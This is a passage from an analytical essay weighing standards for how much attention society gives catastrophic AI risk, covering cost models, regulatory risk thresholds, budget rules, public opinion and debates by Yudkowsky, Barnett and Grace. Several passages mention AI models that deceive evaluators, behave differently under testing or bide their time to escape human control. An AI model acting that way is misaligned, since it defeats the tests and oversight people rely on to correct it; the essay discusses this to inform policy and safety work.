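This pattern comes partly from the formula for effectiveness, which implies that spending 1% of one year's US GDP, nearly $300 billion, would remove only about 0.7% of the removable risk. In practice, the first billion dollars could fund the best neglected ideas and achieve much more than the hundredth billion. Modest spending would then be worthwhile even where the model's recommended amount is zero. Money could also achieve less than the model implies if there are too few trained people to hire. Jones chose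 a wide range of values because there are no data on this, and he told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he could not give the exact right number.

The value of a statistical life is another weak point, because economists estimate it from small risks, often about one in 10,000, and a 1% chance that everyone dies is much larger and different in kind. On the other hand, the answer is too low for anyone who thinks future generations matter, because it gives them no weight.

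Economists disagree even more about how much risk would make advanced AI not worth building. Jones (2025) summarises his earlier work on this in a set of slides. Under one standard assumption about how people value extra consumption (logarithmic utility), they would accept a one-time 33% risk of extinction in return for rapid growth. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than this as people get richer, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. It rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, because people then weigh the risk of dying from AI against the risk of dying from cancer or heart disease.

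Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the limit at 0.28% in their main scenario, even though they assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. They also calculate that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%, and they call present underinvestment "colossal". However, this calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so it estimates how much safety would be worth but doesn't establish that spending could achieve it.

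Even without a precise estimate of the risk, we can expect too little spending on precautions, because a developer pays their full cost while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that train AI models and spend the revenue on safety research.

### Parity with other dangers

In its 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety listed AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was demanding parity, meaning that society should treat AI as seriously as other dangers of a similar size.

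The response to Covid-19 is one benchmark. By Jones's figures, Covid killed about 0.3% of the US population, and people cut their economic activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4%. At the same rate, a 1% risk from AI would justify spending about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. But Jones doubts that 4% was the right amount to spend on Covid. He and two colleagues calculated in 2020 that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%. Matching a past response also repeats any mistakes people made in it. And most of the loss was an immediate reaction to a disease that was already killing people, whereas it is harder to get money for a danger that may never arrive.

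Regulators of dangerous industries use a more exact method. They set a limit on risk and require operators to stay under it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a plant may not expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year, and a risk below one in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, says in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* that a risk between those limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

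AI risk would exceed these limits even at fairly low estimates. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years gives every living person a risk of dying of about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the British nuclear limit. The chance would have to fall below 0.1% a decade to count as tolerable, and below 0.001% a decade to count as broadly acceptable.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell would set a much stricter limit. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if a one-in-ten-million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a current risk of about one in 1,000. The same article gives much higher estimates from Sundar Pichai of Google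 (10%), Elon Musk (20%) and Dario Amodei (25%), but it gives no time period for them. According to NDTV, Russell has also urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

His exact figures are hard to defend, because moving from a limit for meltdowns to one for extinction is a matter of judgement. A limit that became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths would be far lower than his. In a nuclear risk policy available on the Office for Nuclear Regulation's website, British officials also refused to apply precisely the same limits to every industry, since people accept some hazards more readily than others. Airline passengers choose to board, whereas nobody can opt out of extinction, which argues for a stricter limit for AI than for flying. But if AI could cure major diseases, people might reasonably accept more risk to get it.

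Measurement is a bigger difficulty. Aviation engineers can test parts and count failures over many millions of flights, but there are no past AI-caused extinctions from which to estimate a rate. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a numerical limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They still think limits are worth having, because a company that sets one in advance will find it harder to excuse a dangerous model once it is ready to sell. As a compromise, they propose setting a risk limit, using it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and basing most decisions on tests for those capabilities. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit.

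According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established industries start from an explicit level of tolerable risk, but AI developers usually set only capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Without a stated level of tolerable risk, an outsider cannot tell whether a threshold keeps the danger to one in a million or one in ten.

### A fixed share of resources

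A budget rule avoids the need to estimate the risk. The best-known one comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors, who also include Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to what these organisations spend on making AI more capable, and point out that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

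The proposal covers more than AI risk in the strict sense. It includes research on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors at some tasks, understanding a model's inner workings and testing for dangerous capabilities. It also includes making models more reliable, reducing bias and defending against online influence campaigns. A company could spend a third of its budget on this list and use very little of that money to prevent the loss of human control.

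The proposal assumes that more research would make AI safer and that a third is about the right share. Bengio and colleagues defend the first assumption on the grounds that many of the problems have received little work and that greater computing power alone will not solve them. They give no calculation for the share, and it seems best to read the figure as meaning that safety should be one of an AI company's main activities.

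Employees, investors and journalists can understand a simple share, and a company cannot escape it by arguing that the chance of catastrophe is small. But it needs an agreed definition of both safety and the budget. If the four largest US technology companies counted the $650 billion that they planned in early 2026 for AI infrastructure, a third would be about $217 billion, or nearly $200 million for each of the roughly 1,100 people who work full-time on AI safety. A third of researchers' pay alone would be a small fraction of that total. Companies could also reach a third by relabelling work they already planned as safety, and outsiders would struggle to catch them, just as they could not check OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power.

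The rule also measures effort rather than results. A company could meet it and still release a dangerous model, or miss it because it had stopped building dangerous models and needed less safety research. The share would work better as a warning sign than as a target. 2% is so far below a third that disputes over definitions are unlikely to explain the gap, but the difference between 25% and 33% would mean little.

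### The public's own wishes

Campaigners who quote opinion polls often appeal to an unstated democratic standard, under which a society pays enough attention to a risk when its institutions do as much about it as its people want. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* contains a more careful version. It recommends using cost-benefit analysis to assess how much society wants to devote to reducing deaths, but officials should also find out directly what the public is worried about and why.

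The case for this standard is that experts have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a reactor is to fail, but has no better claim than a nurse or a farmer to decide whether the electricity is worth the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could consult the public before setting limits on AI risk, as US nuclear regulators did in the 1980s.

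A democratic standard works less well when people have not thought much about a subject, because the result then depends heavily on which question is asked, as the polls in the previous section show. American institutions fail if the test is whether governments have slowed AI down, as most people say they want. They may well pass if the test is whether politicians give AI the same priority as voters do, since so few voters put it first. Support for slowing AI is probably the better guide to what people would like to happen, but how they rank it against other issues tells us more about what they would give up for it.

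Judging attention by public opinion can also be circular. If news coverage influences which issues the public considers important, as agenda-setting research suggests, then low coverage of AI risk will lead the public to give it low priority, and politicians who ignore it will seem to be following the public's wishes. A panel of citizens who spend several days hearing evidence from both sides would be a better guide than a telephone poll, though it would show what people want after learning about AI more than what they want now. A vote in one country also leaves out people abroad and future generations, who would bear the consequences of a catastrophe too.

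### Sufficiency

By the sufficiency standard, attention is adequate only if safeguards will be ready before anyone needs them, however generous, proportionate or popular the spending is. Bengio and colleagues rely on this idea when they argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They compare AI with climate change, which took governments decades to acknowledge, and warn that decades may be too long for AI.

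In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined part of a society as adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people had already taken every obvious opportunity to save that many lives at that price. This definition separates whether a society has missed an opportunity from whether anyone could profit by taking it, which people often confuse. A housing market can be badly overpriced without giving anyone a way to profit from the error, because nobody can bet against a single house. Similarly, many people may see that a safety measure is worth taking while none of them gains by taking it.

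Yudkowsky's simplest example involves researchers who want citations and funders who want prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither will not happen, even if everyone in the field can see its value. He traced such failures to three causes: the people who decide gain nothing from deciding well, they cannot get reliable information, or everyone follows a bad convention because anyone who abandons it alone will lose out. All three could apply to AI, where executives answer to investors, officials know less than the companies they oversee, and a developer that slows down may lose customers to its rivals.

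A civilisation can be adequate in this sense and still be unsafe. People could take every low-effort opportunity to reduce AI risk and still face a catastrophe if the technical problem is too hard, or miss many of those opportunities and survive because the problem turns out to be easy. One missed opportunity also does not make a whole society inadequate. Someone could have prevented each murder with little effort, but preventing all murders would require surveillance that few people would accept. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns against applying the idea carelessly, describing people who assume that they can outdo existing institutions, do not check why others have failed, and then fail as well.

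Yudkowsky wrote a separate test for a single company or laboratory. An AI researcher had asked him to describe a good project for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. He answered in November 2017 with *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which uses grades from "token" to "excellent" on six dimensions. The table paraphrases what he counted as adequate.

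| Dimension | Adequate level |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | All staff agree to secrecy, and only those who need sensitive information receive it |
| Operational security | A major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders have an explicit long-term commitment to human values and put avoiding harm to humanity first |
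| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent new safety methods has almost unlimited influence within the project |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of every rival |

Yudkowsky thought that no project at the time came close to meeting these conditions. A merger would not help a weak project much, because the combined organisation would be only as secure as its less secure part. His demands are high because he considers alignment extremely difficult, but in *AGI Ruin* he asks only for a significant chance that anyone survives.

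Because the test requires a two-year lead, at most one project in the world can pass it at a time, so it cannot serve as a rule for a whole industry. It is also hard for outsiders to apply. Yudkowsky wrote that a project could essentially get an adequate alignment mindset only by trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, with a partial exception for the researcher Paul Christiano. Someone who doubts their judgement has no independent way to grade a project on the dimension Yudkowsky considers hardest. And if alignment is easier than he believes, many of the conditions are unnecessary. A Lawfare review of his later book with Soares calls its central thesis "unproven" because the risk of extinction depends on three open questions.

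Bengio and colleagues propose a standard for adequate attention that any developer could meet. They would require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Companies that make aircraft and medical devices already produce them. The developer would have to show that its system is safe, rather than officials having to show that it is dangerous. Weak systems would pass easily and more capable ones would find it harder, so people who disagree about how far AI will advance could still accept the same standard. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

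### Responsiveness

Attention may be too low today but still rise in time, or be high for a year and then disappear. Responsiveness is a standard for how attention changes, regardless of its current level. Institutions meet it if they do more when evidence of danger grows and less when that evidence weakens.

This standard underlies Bengio and colleagues' proposal for rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Until such rules exist, they want companies to make if-then commitments. A developer might promise not to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon until specific protections are in place. People who expect slow progress have little reason to object, since they think the condition will not arise soon.

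Governments are unlikely to respond so smoothly on their own. If they swing between neglect and sudden action, as Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner describe, their response may be about right on average but wrong in almost every year. An automatic trigger could help, because politicians would agree on the rule while calm and would not need to find time for it in an emergency.

Triggers depend on good evidence, however, and tests of AI models can miss dangers. Bengio and colleagues note that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a task in testing may succeed after further training or in a slightly different setting, and an advanced model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues therefore want wide safety margins.

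A poorly chosen baseline can also hide growing danger. Many organisations judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the extra risk compared with a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises developers for choosing different baselines. Suppose every new model adds 5% to the danger from the models already on the market. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after 15 such releases the danger has doubled. Risk managers call this the "boiling frog" problem.

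An institution can respond perfectly to changes in risk and still do too little. If a legislature holds one hearing on AI risk a year and moves to two when the danger doubles, its response is proportionate, but one hearing may have been far too few to begin with. Responsiveness can show whether a society is correcting its mistakes but not how large they are, so it works best as a check on one of the other standards.

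### The same facts under all six

The table applies each standard to the United States in autumn 2026. The public was uneasy about AI but gave it low priority, and federal law had not changed even though developers had disclosed serious incidents. Spending on safety was also small. Even at $1 million a year each, the roughly 1,100 full-time safety staff would cost about $1.1 billion, less than 0.01% of US GDP.

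| Standard | Verdict on attention in 2026 | Does it depend on the probability of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Far too little at a 1% risk, if spending works about as well as in Jones's baseline | Yes. Below about 0.3%, the best spending in his baseline is zero. It depends just as much on whether spending works |
| Parity | Too little at a 1% risk per decade, which is ten times the British nuclear limit | Yes, but the risk becomes broadly acceptable only below 0.001% per decade |
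| Fixed share | Too little, if the share of articles is a fair guide to budgets | No |
| Public's wishes | Too little by the wish for a slower pace, and perhaps enough by voters' priorities | No, though it depends on what the public believes |
| Sufficiency | Too little if alignment is hard, and not shown to be enough if it is easy | Partly. It depends on how hard the problem is and how soon dangerous systems arrive |
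| Responsiveness | Mixed, since public concern grew in 2026 while federal law did not change | Only on whether the probability is rising or falling |

The two standards that depend most on probability differ most clearly when the estimate is low. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 0.05% over the next decade. With Jones's baseline values, she should want no spending on the problem. But her estimate equals a risk of one in 20,000 a year, which is half the level British nuclear regulators forbid and 50 times the level they call broadly acceptable. They would still require an operator with that risk to reduce it wherever practicable. Because practicability depends partly on cost, they might accept inaction if no useful measure was affordable, but the operator would have to make that case.

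Someone who thinks catastrophe is too unlikely to deserve attention can reject both standards by assigning it a low enough probability. The fixed share and the public's wishes are harder to reject this way, but by those standards a harmless technology that the public wrongly feared would also count as neglected, and so would one that attracted little safety research because it needed little. A standard that ignores the probability of harm can show that institutions are neglecting what people ask of them, but not that anyone is in danger.

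Developers mostly do not state how much risk they would tolerate, which remains a failing at any plausible probability of harm. Even a sceptic has little reason to defend this. If the danger is as small as she believes, an honest estimate would fall well below any reasonable limit, and stating the limit would require almost nothing of a company beyond producing an estimate that others could check.

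## Whether attention will rise before the danger does

Society may pay too little attention to AI risk in 2026 and still pay enough by the time the danger is greatest. If governments and companies respond as AI becomes more capable, much of the gap could close without a campaign, and people who worry about AI risk could concentrate on making the new rules good. If the response will come too late, someone has to raise the alarm early and risk looking foolish. Writers on AI risk have argued about this for a decade, and events have begun to test some of their forecasts.

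### The case that society responds

People who predict a disaster often forget that other people will try to prevent it. Stefan Schubert (2016) called this error "sleepwalk bias" in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. Karl Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a bloody revolution. Later forecasters expected the world to run short of resources, and in the late 1990s many people feared that the "Y2K" bug would make computers misread the year 2000. Schubert thinks most of these catastrophes could have happened, but people worked hard to prevent them, which the forecasts had not taken into account.

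He thought the error had two causes. First, it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it. Second, people blur predictions ("there will be a disaster") with warnings ("there will be a disaster unless we act"). They have some reason to do this, because everyone expects somebody to act, so a warning about what will happen if nobody does frightens no one. An unconditional prediction is more frightening, and may turn out to be wrong because it frightens people into acting.

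*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert, recommends giving separate probabilities for different responses to the risk. It suggests that people who disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe may be assuming different amounts of regulation and safety work without saying so. One reader replied that a single forecast can still be accurate if it allows for its own effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 30% minus half of whatever figure the experts announce. If they announce 30%, people take precautions and the true chance falls to 15%. If they announce 5%, people relax and the true chance is 27.5%. The only accurate announcement is 20%, because it makes the true chance 20% as well.

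Schubert's readers offered counterexamples to sleepwalk bias itself. European diplomats had more than a month in 1914 to stop a world war and failed. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many lifeboats left with empty seats. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders assumed that the authorities had learned how to prevent deep recessions. One reader noted that settling the matter would require a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to collect. Another doubted that some of the "averted" disasters had ever been coming, which is hard to check because an averted disaster and a false alarm look much the same afterwards.

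Schubert replied that he had only claimed people sleepwalk into disasters less often than forecasters expect, not that they never do. He listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The table shows how each applies to AI risk in autumn 2026.

| Sleepwalking is likelier if ... | Schubert's example | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| the catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react | none | Disputed |
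| people cannot easily see whether it is coming | the 2008 crisis, possibly AGI | Partly true, since incidents are public but experts still disagree about extinction |
| voters care more about immediate problems | climate change | True, since only 6% of US voters put AI in their top two issues |
| conflict or free-riding gets in the way | the First World War, climate change | True, since a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals |
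| the problem is technically harder than it first seemed | none | Unknown |

By these conditions, AI looks more like climate change than like Y2K. Everyone knew when Y2K would happen, and each company could fix its own computers and would suffer if it didn't. Schubert thought his argument gave only some reason to worry less about existential risk, and he warned people not to reduce their efforts because of it.

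### Barnett's inattentive humanity

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, applied Schubert's idea to AI policy. Many stories of AI catastrophe, he wrote, rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which people ignore the danger until it is too late unless a few safety researchers save them. In one scenario, by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets such events as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to worse ones, whereas harm from a strange technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

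Barnett thought the events of 2023 showed that Schubert was right. They included the open letter asking for a pause, the statement on extinction, a congressional hearing, the Bletchley summit and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. All of this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Judging from the timing, Barnett also thought that impressive new language models had caused more of the concern than lobbying by people who were already worried. If so, concern should grow as models improve, even without lobbying.

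He expected rules to become stricter and wider in scope as AI advanced, for three reasons. The first is that people think ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. The second is that AI capabilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to demonstrate failures and study them. The third is that people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

The polls of 2026 support the premise about survival, although people can care about a danger and still put the price of food first. The premise about gradual growth matters most. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team building an AI in a basement, which then improves itself until it far surpasses humans. Barnett agreed that nobody would regulate such a project in time. But by 2023 he thought this scenario very unlikely, because it was clear by then that powerful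 AI would visibly change the world before it could take it over.

If regulation is coming anyway, campaigning for regulation in general adds little, and bad rules are the greater danger. Barnett's example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with support from both parties. It made breaking the digital locks on films and software illegal, even for someone who infringed no copyright. Some critics say it discouraged research on cryptography and left computers less secure. Barnett therefore wanted people concerned about AI risk to help write careful, well-targeted rules, and to work on problems that governments would probably miss, such as value drift, the possibility that the values of future AI systems change slowly over the long run.

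He conceded that rules might not be enough. Alignment could be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would solve it, in which case the world would need to stop AI development. He saw no strong evidence that alignment is that hard.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Six years earlier, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that people who wait for a clear sign before acting will wait too long. He began with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did not report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

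The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to panic over nothing, so each person tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are also trying to look calm. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge, even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without embarrassment.

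Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would do the same for AI, partly because even inventors often cannot tell how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers judge the distance to AGI by how difficult their own work feels, and that work at the frontier always feels difficult.

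Forecasts were no better guide, because they depended on how the question was worded. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every occupation within 121 years. When the question was about every task, the answer was 44 years. Achievements don't settle the matter either, because people can always decide that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

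Yudkowsky was also pessimistic because of what he called the "law of continued failure". A country careless enough to use a nine-digit number as the password for everyone's bank account, he wrote, will not fix the problem after thieves steal 100 million of those numbers. Institutions that could respond well to a warning would mostly have acted without one.

This is too strong as a general law. The shipping industry sent the *Titanic* to sea with too few lifeboats, a plain and serious failure, and within two years governments agreed on a convention requiring lifeboat places for everyone on board. But they acted after about 1,500 people had died, and a society can learn this way only from disasters it survives.

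### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees with Yudkowsky that fear of looking frightened probably makes people too slow to act. But she doubts people are waiting for an alarm or need one, and she thinks fire alarms do not work as he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily once a person in a vest told them to go.

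Grace says concern normally escalates gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes the next one less embarrassing, until the group either leaves or decides that nothing is wrong. She thinks societies do something similar. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated. The US National Academy of Sciences supported their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Biologists' concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, also began with a few people and grew until it led to the Asilomar conference, although some scientists kept objecting until the end.

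Both cases are favourable because fairly few people had to change what they did, and those people gave up much less than AI developers would by slowing down. Concern about Covid and climate change, which Grace also discusses, has spread widely, but people disagree about how much caution is right. Even Hiroshima, perhaps the clearest signal in history, did not make the next step obvious to everyone. Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

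Grace admits that this process does not look "obviously up to the challenge" of AI. She also questions whether the smoke experiment proves that groups underreact, since people alone may be overreacting. The students who stayed said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam, smog or even truth gas. So while Yudkowsky tells people to act now because the uncertainty will never go away, Grace tells them to keep reading the evidence and correct for their own reluctance to look afraid.

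Her most useful observation is that fire alarms are things people build. Long before any fire, and without needing courage, somebody decides how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone should do when they hear it. An AI developer's if-then commitment is a similar alarm, although people can still argue about whether its condition has been met, and the developer can cancel it.

### The executive order that did not last

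On 30 October 2023, Biden signed the order that so encouraged Barnett. *Neuron Makers* explains that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, because the United States had no AI law. The order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share their safety test results.

President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months later. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* expected him to restore some of it, since both administrations had pursued safe and transparent use of AI. Instead, he mostly opposed regulation for the rest of that year. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American leaders dismissing safeguards as a threat to the country's technological leadership and pressing allies to deregulate too. According to Dispatches'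 *AI and Its Discontents*, when Congress would not pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Trump tried to impose the ban by executive order in December 2025. By March 2026, with the midterms approaching, he had begun to accept some regulation on the issues that most worried the public.

The revocation is a serious problem for Barnett's argument. He expected AI safety rules to become stricter as AI improved, but in 2025 AI improved and the most important American rule disappeared. This happened because control of the White House had changed and the new administration cared more about staying ahead of other countries, even though the public was still worried. Barnett was right that governments would pay attention before AI had done much damage, and the president's partial change of course in 2026 suggests that public concern puts pressure on politicians. But he seems to have underestimated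 how easily a government can undo its response. He also chose a fragile example, since a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. The European Union's AI Act is a law and has so far outlasted the change of mood.

Barnett's worry about badly written rules has held up better. *Here's What I Think We Should Do* criticizes Biden administration officials for packing a decade of ideas about technology ethics into their AI policy instead of concentrating on new and major risks. It also counts the reporting duties on frontier developers among the most important provisions of Biden's executive order. When Trump revoked the whole order, those duties ended too. A short order about the most powerful models might have been easier for the next administration to keep, although nobody can know that.

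### Barnett's forecast

In 2023 Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful AI models. A deceptive model might behave well in tests while hiding other goals. He suggested that regulators could require developers to test a model in a realistic simulation, question it after altering its internal settings, or have a separate model check its answers for lies. He did not claim that these methods would catch everything.

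The country had no federal rule of this kind in autumn 2026, but the forecast has about eight years left. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has a market that closely matches Barnett's wording. The list of related questions on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* showed that market at 82% in February 2026, which is inside his range. The same list showed only a 23% chance of a federal AI safety law or executive order during 2026. The 2025 question, on whether the government would try to stop frontier companies from publishing dangerous models, had resolved to "no". Another market, *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*, opened on Manifold in June 2026 and put the chance of a binding federal rule for models roughly as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by the end of the year at 35%.

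So bettors expected rules on deception eventually but doubted that much would happen soon. Their prices are weak evidence, because these markets are often small and few people will think hard about a bet that pays play money in 2035. Barnett's forecast could also prove correct without attention rising in time, since a rule on deception that arrived in 2034 would count even if dangerous systems had been in use for years.

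Some evidence from Britain supports his premise that people think ahead. The country's new AI Safety Institute was planning tests for deception as early as 2023, before anyone had much proof that models deceive. But a government can study a problem without obliging any developer to fix it.

### Alarm becomes respectable

Yudkowsky also made a testable forecast. He wrote that even when AGI was almost complete, the heads of major AI groups would still be publishing articles saying it was foolish to worry that AI might destroy the world. They would tell readers to worry instead about respectable problems, such as bias in loan approvals.

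This looks wrong for several of the leading companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and by September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Someone who says AI could kill everyone may still meet disagreement, but can now cite the people who build it.

Their warnings have not been consistent. The Deep View reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US lawmakers in 2023 that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". By 2024 he was opposing proposed legislation and saying that AGI would "matter much less" than most people think. A warning works poorly as a fire alarm if the person who gave it later plays it down, because listeners can reasonably wonder which statement to believe.

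Yudkowsky also allowed for some late alarm. He wrote that the signs might become so blatant very shortly before the end that sober people would start to say AGI was ten or fifteen years away. If AGI arrives within a few years, he can say that the alarm of 2026 was the late and insufficient kind he described. His account is therefore hard to refute while the outcome is unknown, and the behaviour of company leaders cannot settle the argument on its own.

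His central claim was that an alarm would have to make it common knowledge both that it is acceptable to act and that it is time to act. It has become acceptable to be alarmed about AI, but people have not agreed that it is time to act, let alone on what to do. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm, an achievement that everyone takes to mean AGI is near, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. People once proposed chess, Go, art and the Turing test as signs that AGI was near, but when AI passed each of them, most observers did not conclude that AGI was close. The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 are closer to warning shots, which can frighten people without showing how much time is left.

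Grace's account fits this record better than Yudkowsky's or Barnett's. Concern grew in steps, as respected people made it easier for others to speak, and it sometimes declined. But her account gives no reason to expect this process to finish in time.

### How gradual the danger is

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether people will see the danger early enough to act. Technology tends to change faster than the law, which scholars call the "pacing problem", and Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply this idea to AI that could transform society. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, after the release of ChatGPT forced lawmakers to make major last-minute revisions. Biden's executive order on AI came only 11 months after ChatGPT, but it lasted little longer than that. Judging by these two examples, a government needs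 about three years of warning to pass a lasting law, and about one year to adopt a measure that the next president may cancel.

Democracies may have time to pass a poor law, see it fail and pass a better one if dangerous abilities build up over ten years. If those abilities appear within months, even a capable legislature will be late unless it prepared the rule in advance. Visible danger could also rise suddenly even if AI's abilities improve slowly. A model with the goal of escaping human control has reason to behave well until it can succeed, so the public might not see a smaller failure before the one that matters most.

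Barnett answers that researchers can produce the evidence themselves by deliberately training weaker models to deceive and showing officials how hard the deception is to detect. This would help a good deal, though an experiment in which researchers created the bad behaviour will persuade fewer people than an accident.

### Whether concern produces competent rules

Barnett expected governments to adopt roughly the rules that mainstream AI safety researchers would choose if they were in charge. When he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, what governments would still fail to adopt, Habryka said any system of tests that a deceptive model could not fool. Yudkowsky's law of continued failure implies that Habryka is right, because a government that has neglected a problem is unlikely to handle its hardest part well.

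Competent oversight is difficult even when a developer asks for it. In 2026 OpenAI proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and having it evaluate the most advanced models and measure how far AI can improve itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that important requirements in the proposal's list of duties depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out. A legislature that copied the list into law could create duties that nobody could yet carry out.

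Early concern can also do some harm. In 2023 some people who worried about AI risk feared that public outreach had succeeded too soon, long before any system could cause a catastrophe. If the predicted disaster does not come for years, people may stop listening, or conclude that a weak early rule has dealt with the problem.

Barnett's advice to work on the quality of rules is therefore sounder than his optimism. The advice makes sense if governments are going to act anyway, and even more sense if they are likely to act badly. But it fails if the danger comes suddenly, because there would be no time to improve a rule after seeing how it works. Governments would then need the rule and the people to enforce it ready beforehand, which requires more attention to AI risk than most of them gave it in 2026.

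## The view that catastrophic AI risk gets too much attention

Some researchers and policy analysts think that extinction and the loss of control over AI get more attention than they deserve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people and institutions to control it. Opponents of strict regulation fear that frightened politicians will write bad laws. Critics from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. These arguments are independent, and only the one from AI ethics depends on attention to one problem reducing attention to another.

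### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They call AI "normal" in this sense, but still consider it important and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process by which people and industries change how they work. Electricity didn't show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and jobs. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those numbers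 are now old, but trying a tool is still different from relying on it.

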